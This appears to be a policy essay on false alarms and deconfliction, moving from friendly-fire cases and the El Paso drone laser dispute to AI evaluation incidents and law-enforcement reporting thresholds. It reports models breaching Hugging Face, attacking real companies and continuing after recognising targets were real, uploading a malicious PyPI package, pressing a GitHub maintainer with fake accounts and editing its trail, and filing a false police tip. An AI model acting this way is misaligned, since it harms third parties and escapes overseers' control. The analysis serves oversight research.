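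Investigators found that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). But they failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for pressing a warning until the person in charge responds to it. If there had been no time to learn more, even a 27% chance could have justified firing, since a missile can kill dozens of sailors and each jet carried two people.

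Warnings came, but too late or too quietly. A lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly markings on an object that others had identified as a missile, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch took almost five minutes to order anyone to hold fire. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second launch. The delay still endangered people, because Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet, though it never fired at that one. The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

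Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three similar cruisers, gave a more detailed account before the Navy published its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply and another had recognised the jet by its radar. The second operator seems to have reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier also said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but she didn't repeat it forcefully enough. Eyer didn't name his sources, but his account fits the Navy's finding that people had the information and did not insist on it.

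Eyer also predicted that the Navy would blame one captain for a failure that went well beyond his ship. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but acknowledged that earlier actions beyond his control had limited his choices. They also found problems with the systems and with the group as a whole. Officials later said that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. Each body that acts on an alert can therefore be at fault for how it handled it, even when all of them share a defect that none could have fixed alone.

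### Three fighters over Kuwait

Much less is known about the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

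How the three US F-15Es were shot down remains unconfirmed. The first reports suggested missiles fired from the ground. Later reports, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cited unnamed sources who believed that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered the country. Both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained why these didn't prevent the attack. In September, Congressional Research Service data still listed the jets as friendly fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), which confirms the type of accident but not its cause.

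Such errors can also occur within one country's forces. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes a preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

### Texas, February 2026

A case in Texas is closer to AI oversight because separate government departments made similar mistakes in peacetime. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon), explains that in December 2025 the department had given commanders on the ground more discretion to act against drones over its sites. The Pentagon also had a laser that could disable drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civilian flying, was worried about the laser's effect on passing aircraft and planned to discuss it with the Pentagon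 later in February 2026.

Customs and Border Protection used the laser before that meeting. According to sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026), the defence secretary had agreed to the loan, and the agency had fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an army base at El Paso, without telling the FAA. One source said the agency had shot down a balloon.

Late on Tuesday 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace within ten miles of El Paso closed for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". It lifted the order the next morning, after about eight hours. By then airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and medical flights had diverted, according to The Texas Tribune. The mayor said some patients ended up in hospitals about 40 miles away. The FAA had not consulted the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security, according to CBS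 News sources cited by The Independent. So the FAA had responded to an uncoordinated act without coordinating its own response, and the city first learned of the dispute when the airspace closed.

About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to destroy a drone that looked threatening in military airspace near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to the border agency, which had launched it without telling the military. The soldiers' suspicion was understandable, because the government detects about 148 drones a day near the southern border and smugglers use them regularly. Only the border agency could have told the soldiers that the drone was its own. The FAA then closed more airspace, but this time the closure didn't affect commercial flights.

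The accounts conflict on several points:

| Question | What different accounts state |
|---|---|
| What did the first laser hit? | The administration spoke of Mexican cartel drones but gave no evidence. ABC's source said a balloon, and DefenseScoop later reported Mylar balloons. The Associated Press reported that nothing was hit. |
| When did El Paso's airspace close? | ABC and The Texas Tribune reported it on 11 February. A later Reuters article gave 18 February, which must be a mistake. |
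| When did the military destroy the drone? | Reuters gave 25 February and the Associated Press the following day. |
| Was poor communication to blame? | The transportation secretary said he didn't think so. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that leaders of the agencies had acknowledged serious failures between them. |

*Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) is the source of the Associated Press version, and *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) is the later Reuters article. Cantwell described the agencies' admission, made in a classified briefing on 4 March, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published. The law already required agencies with anti-drone powers to coordinate with the FAA, but the agencies in El Paso did not comply. Cantwell warned against treating such coordination as "mere box-checking".

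On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon, based on an assessment that found the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Testers had fired it at part of an old Boeing 767 and checked that it would shut off when it detected an airliner's signal. *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the laser once stopped working unexpectedly, and testers found that it had detected an unrelated plane miles away, approaching Albuquerque. The assessment answers much of the FAA's original concern, but it doesn't show whether the laser would shut off for a small government drone that broadcasts no such signal. The agencies have not released the agreement.

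In November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed a broader pact that gives them a common process for approving equipment. Vincent (2026) reported in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that the FAA will assess new anti-drone systems, including whether their deconfliction measures are adequate, and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the pact also requires the departments to announce their own drone flights to each other, a requirement that would have prevented the Fort Hancock incident.

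### What carries over to AI oversight

Sensors detected something real in every one of these cases, and most of the weapons worked. Better detection would have done little to prevent the accidents, because someone else on the same side usually had the missing information. The AWACS crew had friendly signals on their screens, people on the Truman knew where their jets were, and the border agency knew about its own drone. In the invented AI case, the agency knew that the probing that looked hostile to the developer was its own. Oversight bodies may also benefit most from a quick way to ask others what they know before responding.

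Practical drift probably carries over as well. A developer may promise to notify a government institute before a risky test, then stop doing so for tests that seem routine. The institute may still assume that any activity without a notice is hostile. Reviewing the written agreement would not reveal this problem, but joint exercises could if participants follow their everyday habits instead of the manual.

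Gettysburg's crew also needed to know when a source of identification had failed. If a shared alert feed stops working, its users should hear at once, or they may take the silence as reassurance or as a threat. Warnings also need a form that people recognise and a recipient with the power to act. The US Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but the separate bodies that watch AI systems have no equivalent.

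Military identification methods transfer poorly to software, which has no reliable equivalent of IFF. Network addresses often identify only the company that rents out the machines, and a program can use any name. Hugging Face's defenders, for example, could not tell which model had attacked them. If ordinary programs carry no identifying signal, silence is not evidence of hostility. In the earlier calculation, all 900 friendly objects would appear silent along with the 100 hostile ones, and the chance that a silent object was hostile would stay at 10%.

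Developers could attach digital signatures to their agents' traffic, much as IFF uses secret codes. A valid signature would show that whoever sent the traffic had the right key. But an agent that had escaped its test might not sign anything, and one that had stolen a key could sign as someone else. Organisations running secret operations would also refuse to identify themselves. A registry of planned tests could help in some of these cases, but only as far as people kept its entries complete and accurate.

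Even with a perfect identification signal, an oversight body would still have to decide whether to stop the activity. A pilot who learns that an aircraft is friendly knows not to shoot, but a company that learns that an intruder belongs to OpenAI still has to deal with the intrusion. OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face, yet the defenders had good reason to block its agents. For an oversight body, knowing the owner mainly shows whom to phone and makes a hostile state a less likely explanation.

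Unlike Gettysburg's captain, oversight bodies can reverse many of their responses. A company can block an address for ten minutes while it makes a call, then restore the connection if the traffic proves harmless. This usually does little harm, although blocking a hospital's or a cloud provider's traffic could do serious harm within those ten minutes. Publicly accusing a state or destroying data is much harder to undo, so there is a stronger case for waiting before doing either.

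Military forces usually have a common commander who can order everyone to stop. The admiral on the Truman had that authority but didn't use it in time. In Texas, the White House was able to intervene after a few hours because every agency involved answered to the president. There is no common superior over a developer in California, the British institute testing its model, and a foreign company whose servers the model has entered.

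## Tests and secret operations mistaken for attacks

The helicopters over Iraq and the jets in the Red Sea were doing nothing hostile, but a security test has to resemble an attack to measure anything. A fake email that no employee would believe reveals little about the employees, and a developer can learn how well a model hacks only by letting it really try. Anyone who doesn't know about the test therefore sees the same thing they would see in an attack.

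Sharper instruments don't solve this, because a signal helps to separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

odds of an attack rather than a test, after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal in an attack ÷ chance of the signal in a test)

Defenders can't distinguish a perfectly realistic test from an attack by reading their logs. Suppose that a company's defenders see 20 similar intrusions over several years, of which 18 are attacks and 2 are tests that went astray. The chance that any one of them is an attack is 90%, and the logs can't change that. Asking the people who run tests can. If testers acknowledge 95% of stray tests and nobody acknowledges an attack, the unacknowledged intrusions will include 18 attacks and, on average, 0.1 tests. The chance that an unacknowledged intrusion is an attack is then above 99%. But if the testers don't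 know what their own test is doing, their silence isn't evidence of an attack, and the chance stays at 90%.

A test that does damage deserves a response, whoever ran it, but accusing someone or striking back at them is justified only if they are responsible. A harmless test can lead to a wrong accusation as easily as a damaging one.

### A phishing page, a courthouse and a web forum

In August 2018 the security company Lookout found a copy of the login page for the Democratic Party's voter database and warned the Democratic National Committee, which reported an attempted hack to the FBI. The committee had reason to suspect an attack. Russian military intelligence had broken into its computers in 2016, and Microsoft had announced that week that it had seized websites on which Russian hackers imitated the US Senate and two think tanks. Within a day of the story becoming public, the committee's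 security chief, Bob Lord, said the page was a test arranged for the Michigan Democratic Party without the national party's permission.

Taking the page down was right in any case, because it could have collected real passwords, but the public announcement was a mistake. By the time Lord corrected the announcement, the committee had used the episode to call on the Trump administration to do more to protect voting systems.

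Iowa's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, and on the night of 11 September 2019 two Coalfire employees broke into the Dallas County courthouse and set off the alarm. They showed the deputies who arrived a letter of authorisation, and the deputies confirmed it by phone. But the sheriff held that the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building, and he had the men arrested and jailed. State officials said they had not expected the test to include a forced entry. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. Six years later the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

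The US military also knew who ran the forum for extremists that it took down in 2008. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up the site to gather intelligence on its users. Former officials later told The Washington Post that American commanders believed extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on troops in Iraq. The CIA objected that closing it would destroy a valuable source, but the military prevailed. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, and several Saudi princes were furious at losing the site.

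The forum was a trap, so it had to attract real extremists, who could use it to plan attacks. The agencies had discussed this before the military acted, so more deconfliction would not have saved the site, though it might have spared the other servers. The agencies disagreed about whether the intelligence was worth the danger to the troops, and someone with authority over both agencies had to decide.

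### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face was dealing with a real intrusion by OpenAI's models while OpenAI believed it was running an exercise. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet against the rules. Responders traced a 27 June alert to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They replaced the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

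This was the reverse of the Democrats' error. The responders knew that the activity came from a test, which may have made it seem harmless. But they couldn't predict what the agents would do next just from knowing who was responsible.

From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The company could not identify the model, but considered that it might be a commercial one whose restrictions someone had broken or an open-weight one that never had any. In fact, a developer had relaxed its own model's restrictions to run a test,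 a possibility the disclosure did not mention.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, hired outside investigators and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a defender who submits thousands of attack commands looks much like an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that avoids this problem by vetting defenders in advance and giving them fuller use of its models.

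On 17 July, before either company knew that they shared an incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. If anyone at Hugging Face had asked whether the intruder was an OpenAI test, OpenAI would probably have said no in good faith. Calling the developer is usually the easiest way to check an alert, but a call that day would have falsely reassured Hugging Face.

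Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside its own network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. A few exact identifiers produced a match almost at once, after general descriptions of the attack had been public for four days without producing one.

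Identifying the source took a week after the intrusion ended. On the last day of that week, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the case as a sign that hackers were moving from AI-assisted to AI-led operations. OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July, and a week later it disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

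A hasty counterattack during that week could have hit a bystander, because the agents had directed much of the intrusion from a machine that a cloud company's customer was using for something else. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes Hugging Face's later account of recovering some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion. Anyone who disabled the machine, believing it belonged to the attacker, would have stopped some of the harm but punished the customer.

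Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company: "This would be an international crisis". This is plausible, because officials would probably have doubted a Chinese company's claim that its test had gone astray. The damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, so the crisis would have come entirely from beliefs about who was responsible. Hugging Face helped avoid such a crisis by stating plainly that it did not know who that was.

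Hugging Face still had to deal with the damage after learning that the intrusion came from a test. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from the hacking exercise across the company's machines, and staff struggled to distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

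Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and an AI safety group later sued the company. People can reasonably disagree about how severe these responses should be, but they at least targeted the organisation that ran the test.

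### What Anthropic found in its records

In a useful instance of cross-triggering, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own hacking evaluations for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

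Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, far below the 8% in AISI's test. The monitor in the earlier example, with its 90% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate, would have caught five of the six but also flagged about 1,410 harmless runs. Anthropic found in a day what it had missed for three months partly because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had helped run the evaluations. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account three days later. No victim escalated against the wrong culprit, but only because none had escalated at all. In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. If that company had discovered the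 theft in April, it would have had no reason to suspect an AI developer.

In one test, an outside defence did work without anyone knowing the source of the threat. A Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

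In these incidents Claude made the opposite mistake, treating real organisations as part of an exercise. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one evaluation the invented target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude attacked the real company. When real security scanners began to install the PyPI package, Claude took them for scripted characters in the test. It also saw the 2026 date on the machines as evidence that someone had staged the scene.

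The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was not part of the exercise. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and suggests that a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope might have prevented them. Such a prompt would not have addressed Opus 4.7's decision to continue after it recognised that its targets were real.

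### A government institute's test on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute traced its incident fastest. Its security team noticed the odd traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the staff running the evaluation began to review the agent's actions within minutes. Both groups worked for the institute, and the traffic came from the institute's own machines.

Outsiders had much less information. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code for a public software project on GitHub and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake had put similar pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression program. Someone planted a back door in the program in 2024, and many experts suspected a state. A maintainer who remembered that case would have had good reason to suspect another such campaign.

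Several runs could also look like one persistent attacker. AISI found that an agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents in the same evaluation had followed them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, as a guilty person would.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Both dealt with the danger without needing to know who was behind it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

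A public accusation would have been awkward to answer if it had come first. An investigator who traced the fake accounts to British government computers would have correctly identified who owned the machines but not what the owner intended, and the natural conclusion, that Britain was sabotaging public software, would have been false.

### A murder tip and twenty visa applications

An AI test can also send a false report directly to an oversight body. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a tip through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited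 logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

The tip was a simple case of circular reporting. The police had published a description and a street, and the model repeated both as if it were a witness. A detective who compared the tip with the case file would have found that the two matched, because the details had come from the police.

The false homicide tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports their statement that nobody forwarded it to the centre that vets such information. If someone had, it could have wasted hours of work, given the victim's family false hope and wrongly cast suspicion on a local resident who happened to match it but had no connection to any AI test. Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to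 "a person" who knowingly gives one, so it does not obviously cover what the model did.

Anthropic's models also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they submitted one in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. The applications were incomplete, and the models sent them after practice versions of websites failed to load, according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. They did little direct harm, but an official who noticed 19 defective applications in a month might have suspected fraud, or a foreign service probing the site, and investigated the fictitious applicants.

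Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects them, but makes it harder for another agency with a puzzling form on file to recognise that it came from the same source.

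### Where the delay arose

Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The dates show how much of each delay came before and after the tester learned of the problem.

| Incident in 2026 | First effect | Tester recognised it | Affected party heard from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July, on production systems | 20 July | 20 July |
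| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | April, in the earliest case | 24 July | 27 July, for those it could reach |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account |
| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May, then August | Between August and early October | Early October |

The police waited 81 days to learn where the tip had come from. Anthropic did not know either for the first 72 days, and then took nine more to tell them. That delay is hard to excuse entirely, since in July the company had notified the victims of much more complicated incidents within three days. But even telling the police on the day it found out would have shortened their wait by only a ninth.

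A duty to report promptly can therefore remove only the smaller part of such a delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House announced such a duty after these disclosures. A registry of planned tests would have the same gap if it recorded only what the testers expected their models to do. To shorten the larger part, testers have to watch what their agents do during a test. AISI is building monitors that can flag or block actions outside a test's limits as they happen, and Anthropic plans to expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation records.

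## Why bodies report too readily

A duty to report promptly does not specify how sure a body must be before it reports. Some attacks will succeed while it waits for certainty, but if it reports every suspicion, the few real threats will be hard to find among the rest. The best threshold lies between these extremes and depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but the body that sets it rarely suffers the harm from both.

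### The reporting threshold

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, meaning a real threat that the body keeps to itself. If the body reports, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

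report when p > F ÷ (F + M)

With F at 1 and M at 1,000, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Nearly all reports made at that threshold are wrong, but making them is still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to keep a smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast.

But a false report also takes up other people's time. Suppose an agency has to open an investigation and a cloud company has to check its machines, which costs them 19 in total. The full cost of a false alarm is then 20, and the threshold that suits everyone is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%.

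In the earlier example, 90 of the monitor's 10,089 alerts were right, or 0.9%, which is above 0.1% but below 2%. Reporting them all looks worthwhile to the owner, who loses 9,999 to false alarms but avoids losing 90,000 to misses. The other bodies lose 189,981, so they and the owner together are about 110,000 worse off than if the owner had reported nothing.

The damage is greater still if the agency can't investigate every report. Suppose it can investigate only 1,000 and has no way to rank them. If it receives all 10,089 alerts, it will find about 9 of the 90 threats. If the owner forwards only the 181 events that two independent monitors both flagged, the agency can investigate them all and find 81 threats.

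The formula also assumes that a report would prevent the harm. If police would stop only one reported attack in five, failing to report an attack does, on average, a fifth as much harm, and the best threshold for everyone rises to 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%.

### How blame moves the threshold

After a disaster, people look for whoever had a warning and kept quiet, and seldom for whoever sent the hundred useless reports that investigators were reading at the time. Blame therefore makes a miss worse, but only for the body that might have reported. If lawsuits, lost customers and ruined careers would add 9,000 to its losses from a miss, its own M becomes 10,000 and its threshold falls to about 0.01%. The harm to victims hasn't changed, so the threshold that is best for everyone is still 2%. It would be in this body's interest to report even an alert with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right, which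 is about a hundredth of that 2% threshold.

A company can also report too rarely. If strangers would suffer the harm and nobody would blame the company, it may count only a small part of M. A company that counts 10 of the 1,000 will report only when the probability is above 9%.

| Whose costs count | False alarm | Miss | Report above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that expects strangers to bear the harm and no blame | 1 | 10 | 9% |
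| All bodies together | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| A reporter that counts the victims' harm in full | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The same reporter when it also fears blame | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The same company can therefore report too little before a disaster and too much after it.

### Banks that file to protect themselves

Banks have had this problem for decades. In the United States, they must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to file, while the law protects it from lawsuits by customers it reports. The bank is also forbidden to tell the customer about the report, so the customer has no chance to clear up a misunderstanding. Bankers call the result defensive filing, or reporting more to protect the bank than to inform the police.

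In the economist Előd Takáts's 2011 paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, he modelled how banks respond to fines for missed reports. In his model, higher fines eventually make banks report so much that investigators learn less, and he found American data consistent with it. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, covered 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept count, a median of about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute had an interest in making the burden look pointless, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so 4% probably understates their use. The figure also doesn't show why banks filed the reports, since a sincere report can still get no follow-up.

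Banks that don't report face paperwork as well as possible fines. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, acknowledged banks' complaint that they had to document decisions not to file in ever more detail, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If D is the cost of justifying a decision not to report, the threshold becomes (F − D) ÷ (F + M). Once D equals F, the cost of a false report, the threshold is zero and the bank should report everything.

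In October 2025 the regulators tried to reduce these costs, responding to what Davis Polk (2025), a law firm, called longtime industry requests. Under the guidance that NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, published with the others, banks need not document a decision not to file. If they choose to, "a short, concise statement" will usually do. Earlier guidance had suggested a new report at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* notes that some had treated this as a requirement. The regulators clarified that it is not. In announcing the changes, FinCEN (2025) quoted Hurley's aim to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Banks can still be fined for not filing a report they should have filed, so the main reason for defensive filing remains.

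An official inquiry can also set off a report. When police demand a customer's records, the bank learns that someone suspects the customer. US regulators tell banks that an inquiry doesn't by itself require a report but may be relevant to assessing the customer's risk. A cautious bank reviews the account, becomes suspicious of transfers it had thought harmless, and files a report. The report looks to the investigators like independent suspicion, although their own inquiry prompted it.

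This loop probably can't grow without limit. If 4% of reports lead to an inquiry, and every inquiry produced one new report, each report would lead to an average of 0.04 new ones. If each inquiry went to ten banks and all of them filed, the average would still be only 0.4. The greater danger is false corroboration, and stating in each report whether an inquiry had prompted it would largely remove that danger. Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many of them inquiries prompt.

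A bank that suspects a customer often closes the account. This is sensible, but it warns the customer and cuts off the transactions that investigators were following. Police who want to keep watching can ask the bank to leave the account open, in what is known as a keep-open letter. FinCEN's 2007 guidance recommends a written request with an end date no more than six months away. The bank may refuse, and it must keep reporting suspicious activity either way. If it agrees, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 protects it from penalties for keeping the account open. For the bank to get that protection, a federal agency must first notify FinCEN, so one office knows about the request even if other investigators don't. The letter also makes the agency answerable for the risk of leaving the account open.

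### The report that OpenAI did not make

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided not to. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies, summarises this account from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

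O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required before it would call the police. That standard was more demanding than the formula's 2% threshold. A reviewer who put the chance of a killing at 5% should have reported it under the formula, but few people would call a 5% risk credible and imminent.

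By banning the user, OpenAI also lost its best view of her activity. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had released her name. OpenAI told no one when it closed the first account, so it gave nobody else a chance to monitor her. A bank that closed an account this way would at least have had to consider filing a report.

A report might not have saved anyone. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and police might have visited once and found no grounds to act. Hindsight also makes it easy to judge this one account. A fair assessment would count how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published that number. But the people who died had no say in where the company set its threshold for reporting, and they suffered nearly all the harm from a missed threat.

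Officials quickly blamed OpenAI. Solomon summoned its safety team, and he and other ministers threatened to change the law (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether it should go to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The Government of British Columbia (2026) blamed OpenAI for its "documented failure to notify law enforcement", and in September the province sued the company in California. The attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

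OpenAI now reports more readily. It no longer expects a user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time before it refers an account, and O’Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. Blame can't explain the whole change, because O’Leary wrote that work on the new criteria began several months before her letter, when few people outside the company knew about the account. But almost all the pressure since then has been to report more.

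### Referrals by the hundred

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a few cases go to a deeper investigation. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the number has risen or how often the referrals are right. Even a low success rate would not show that OpenAI reports too readily. If every referral only just met the 2% threshold, 200 of them would include about four real threats and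 would still be worth making.

The number of reports stays low mainly because people review what the software flags. Suppose that 50 of a service's 500 million users are planning a killing, and that the software flags 90% of them along with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag 45 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only 0.09% of its flags will be right. To raise that share to 2%, reviewers would have to dismiss about 96% of the harmless flags without dismissing any of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who remembers Tumbler Ridge will find it hard to dismiss so many.

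A few cases have become public:

| Place | What the user wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August 2026 | That he had bought a rifle, naming Anthropic's chief executive as his target | Anthropic banned him and told police; he said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by early September |
| Florida, September 2026 | That she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and had a new gun | Deputies arrested her on a felony charge; she said she used AI like a diary |
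| Brazil, 2026 | Plans to kill his son and attack police, according to the accusation | Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag; he denies guilt |
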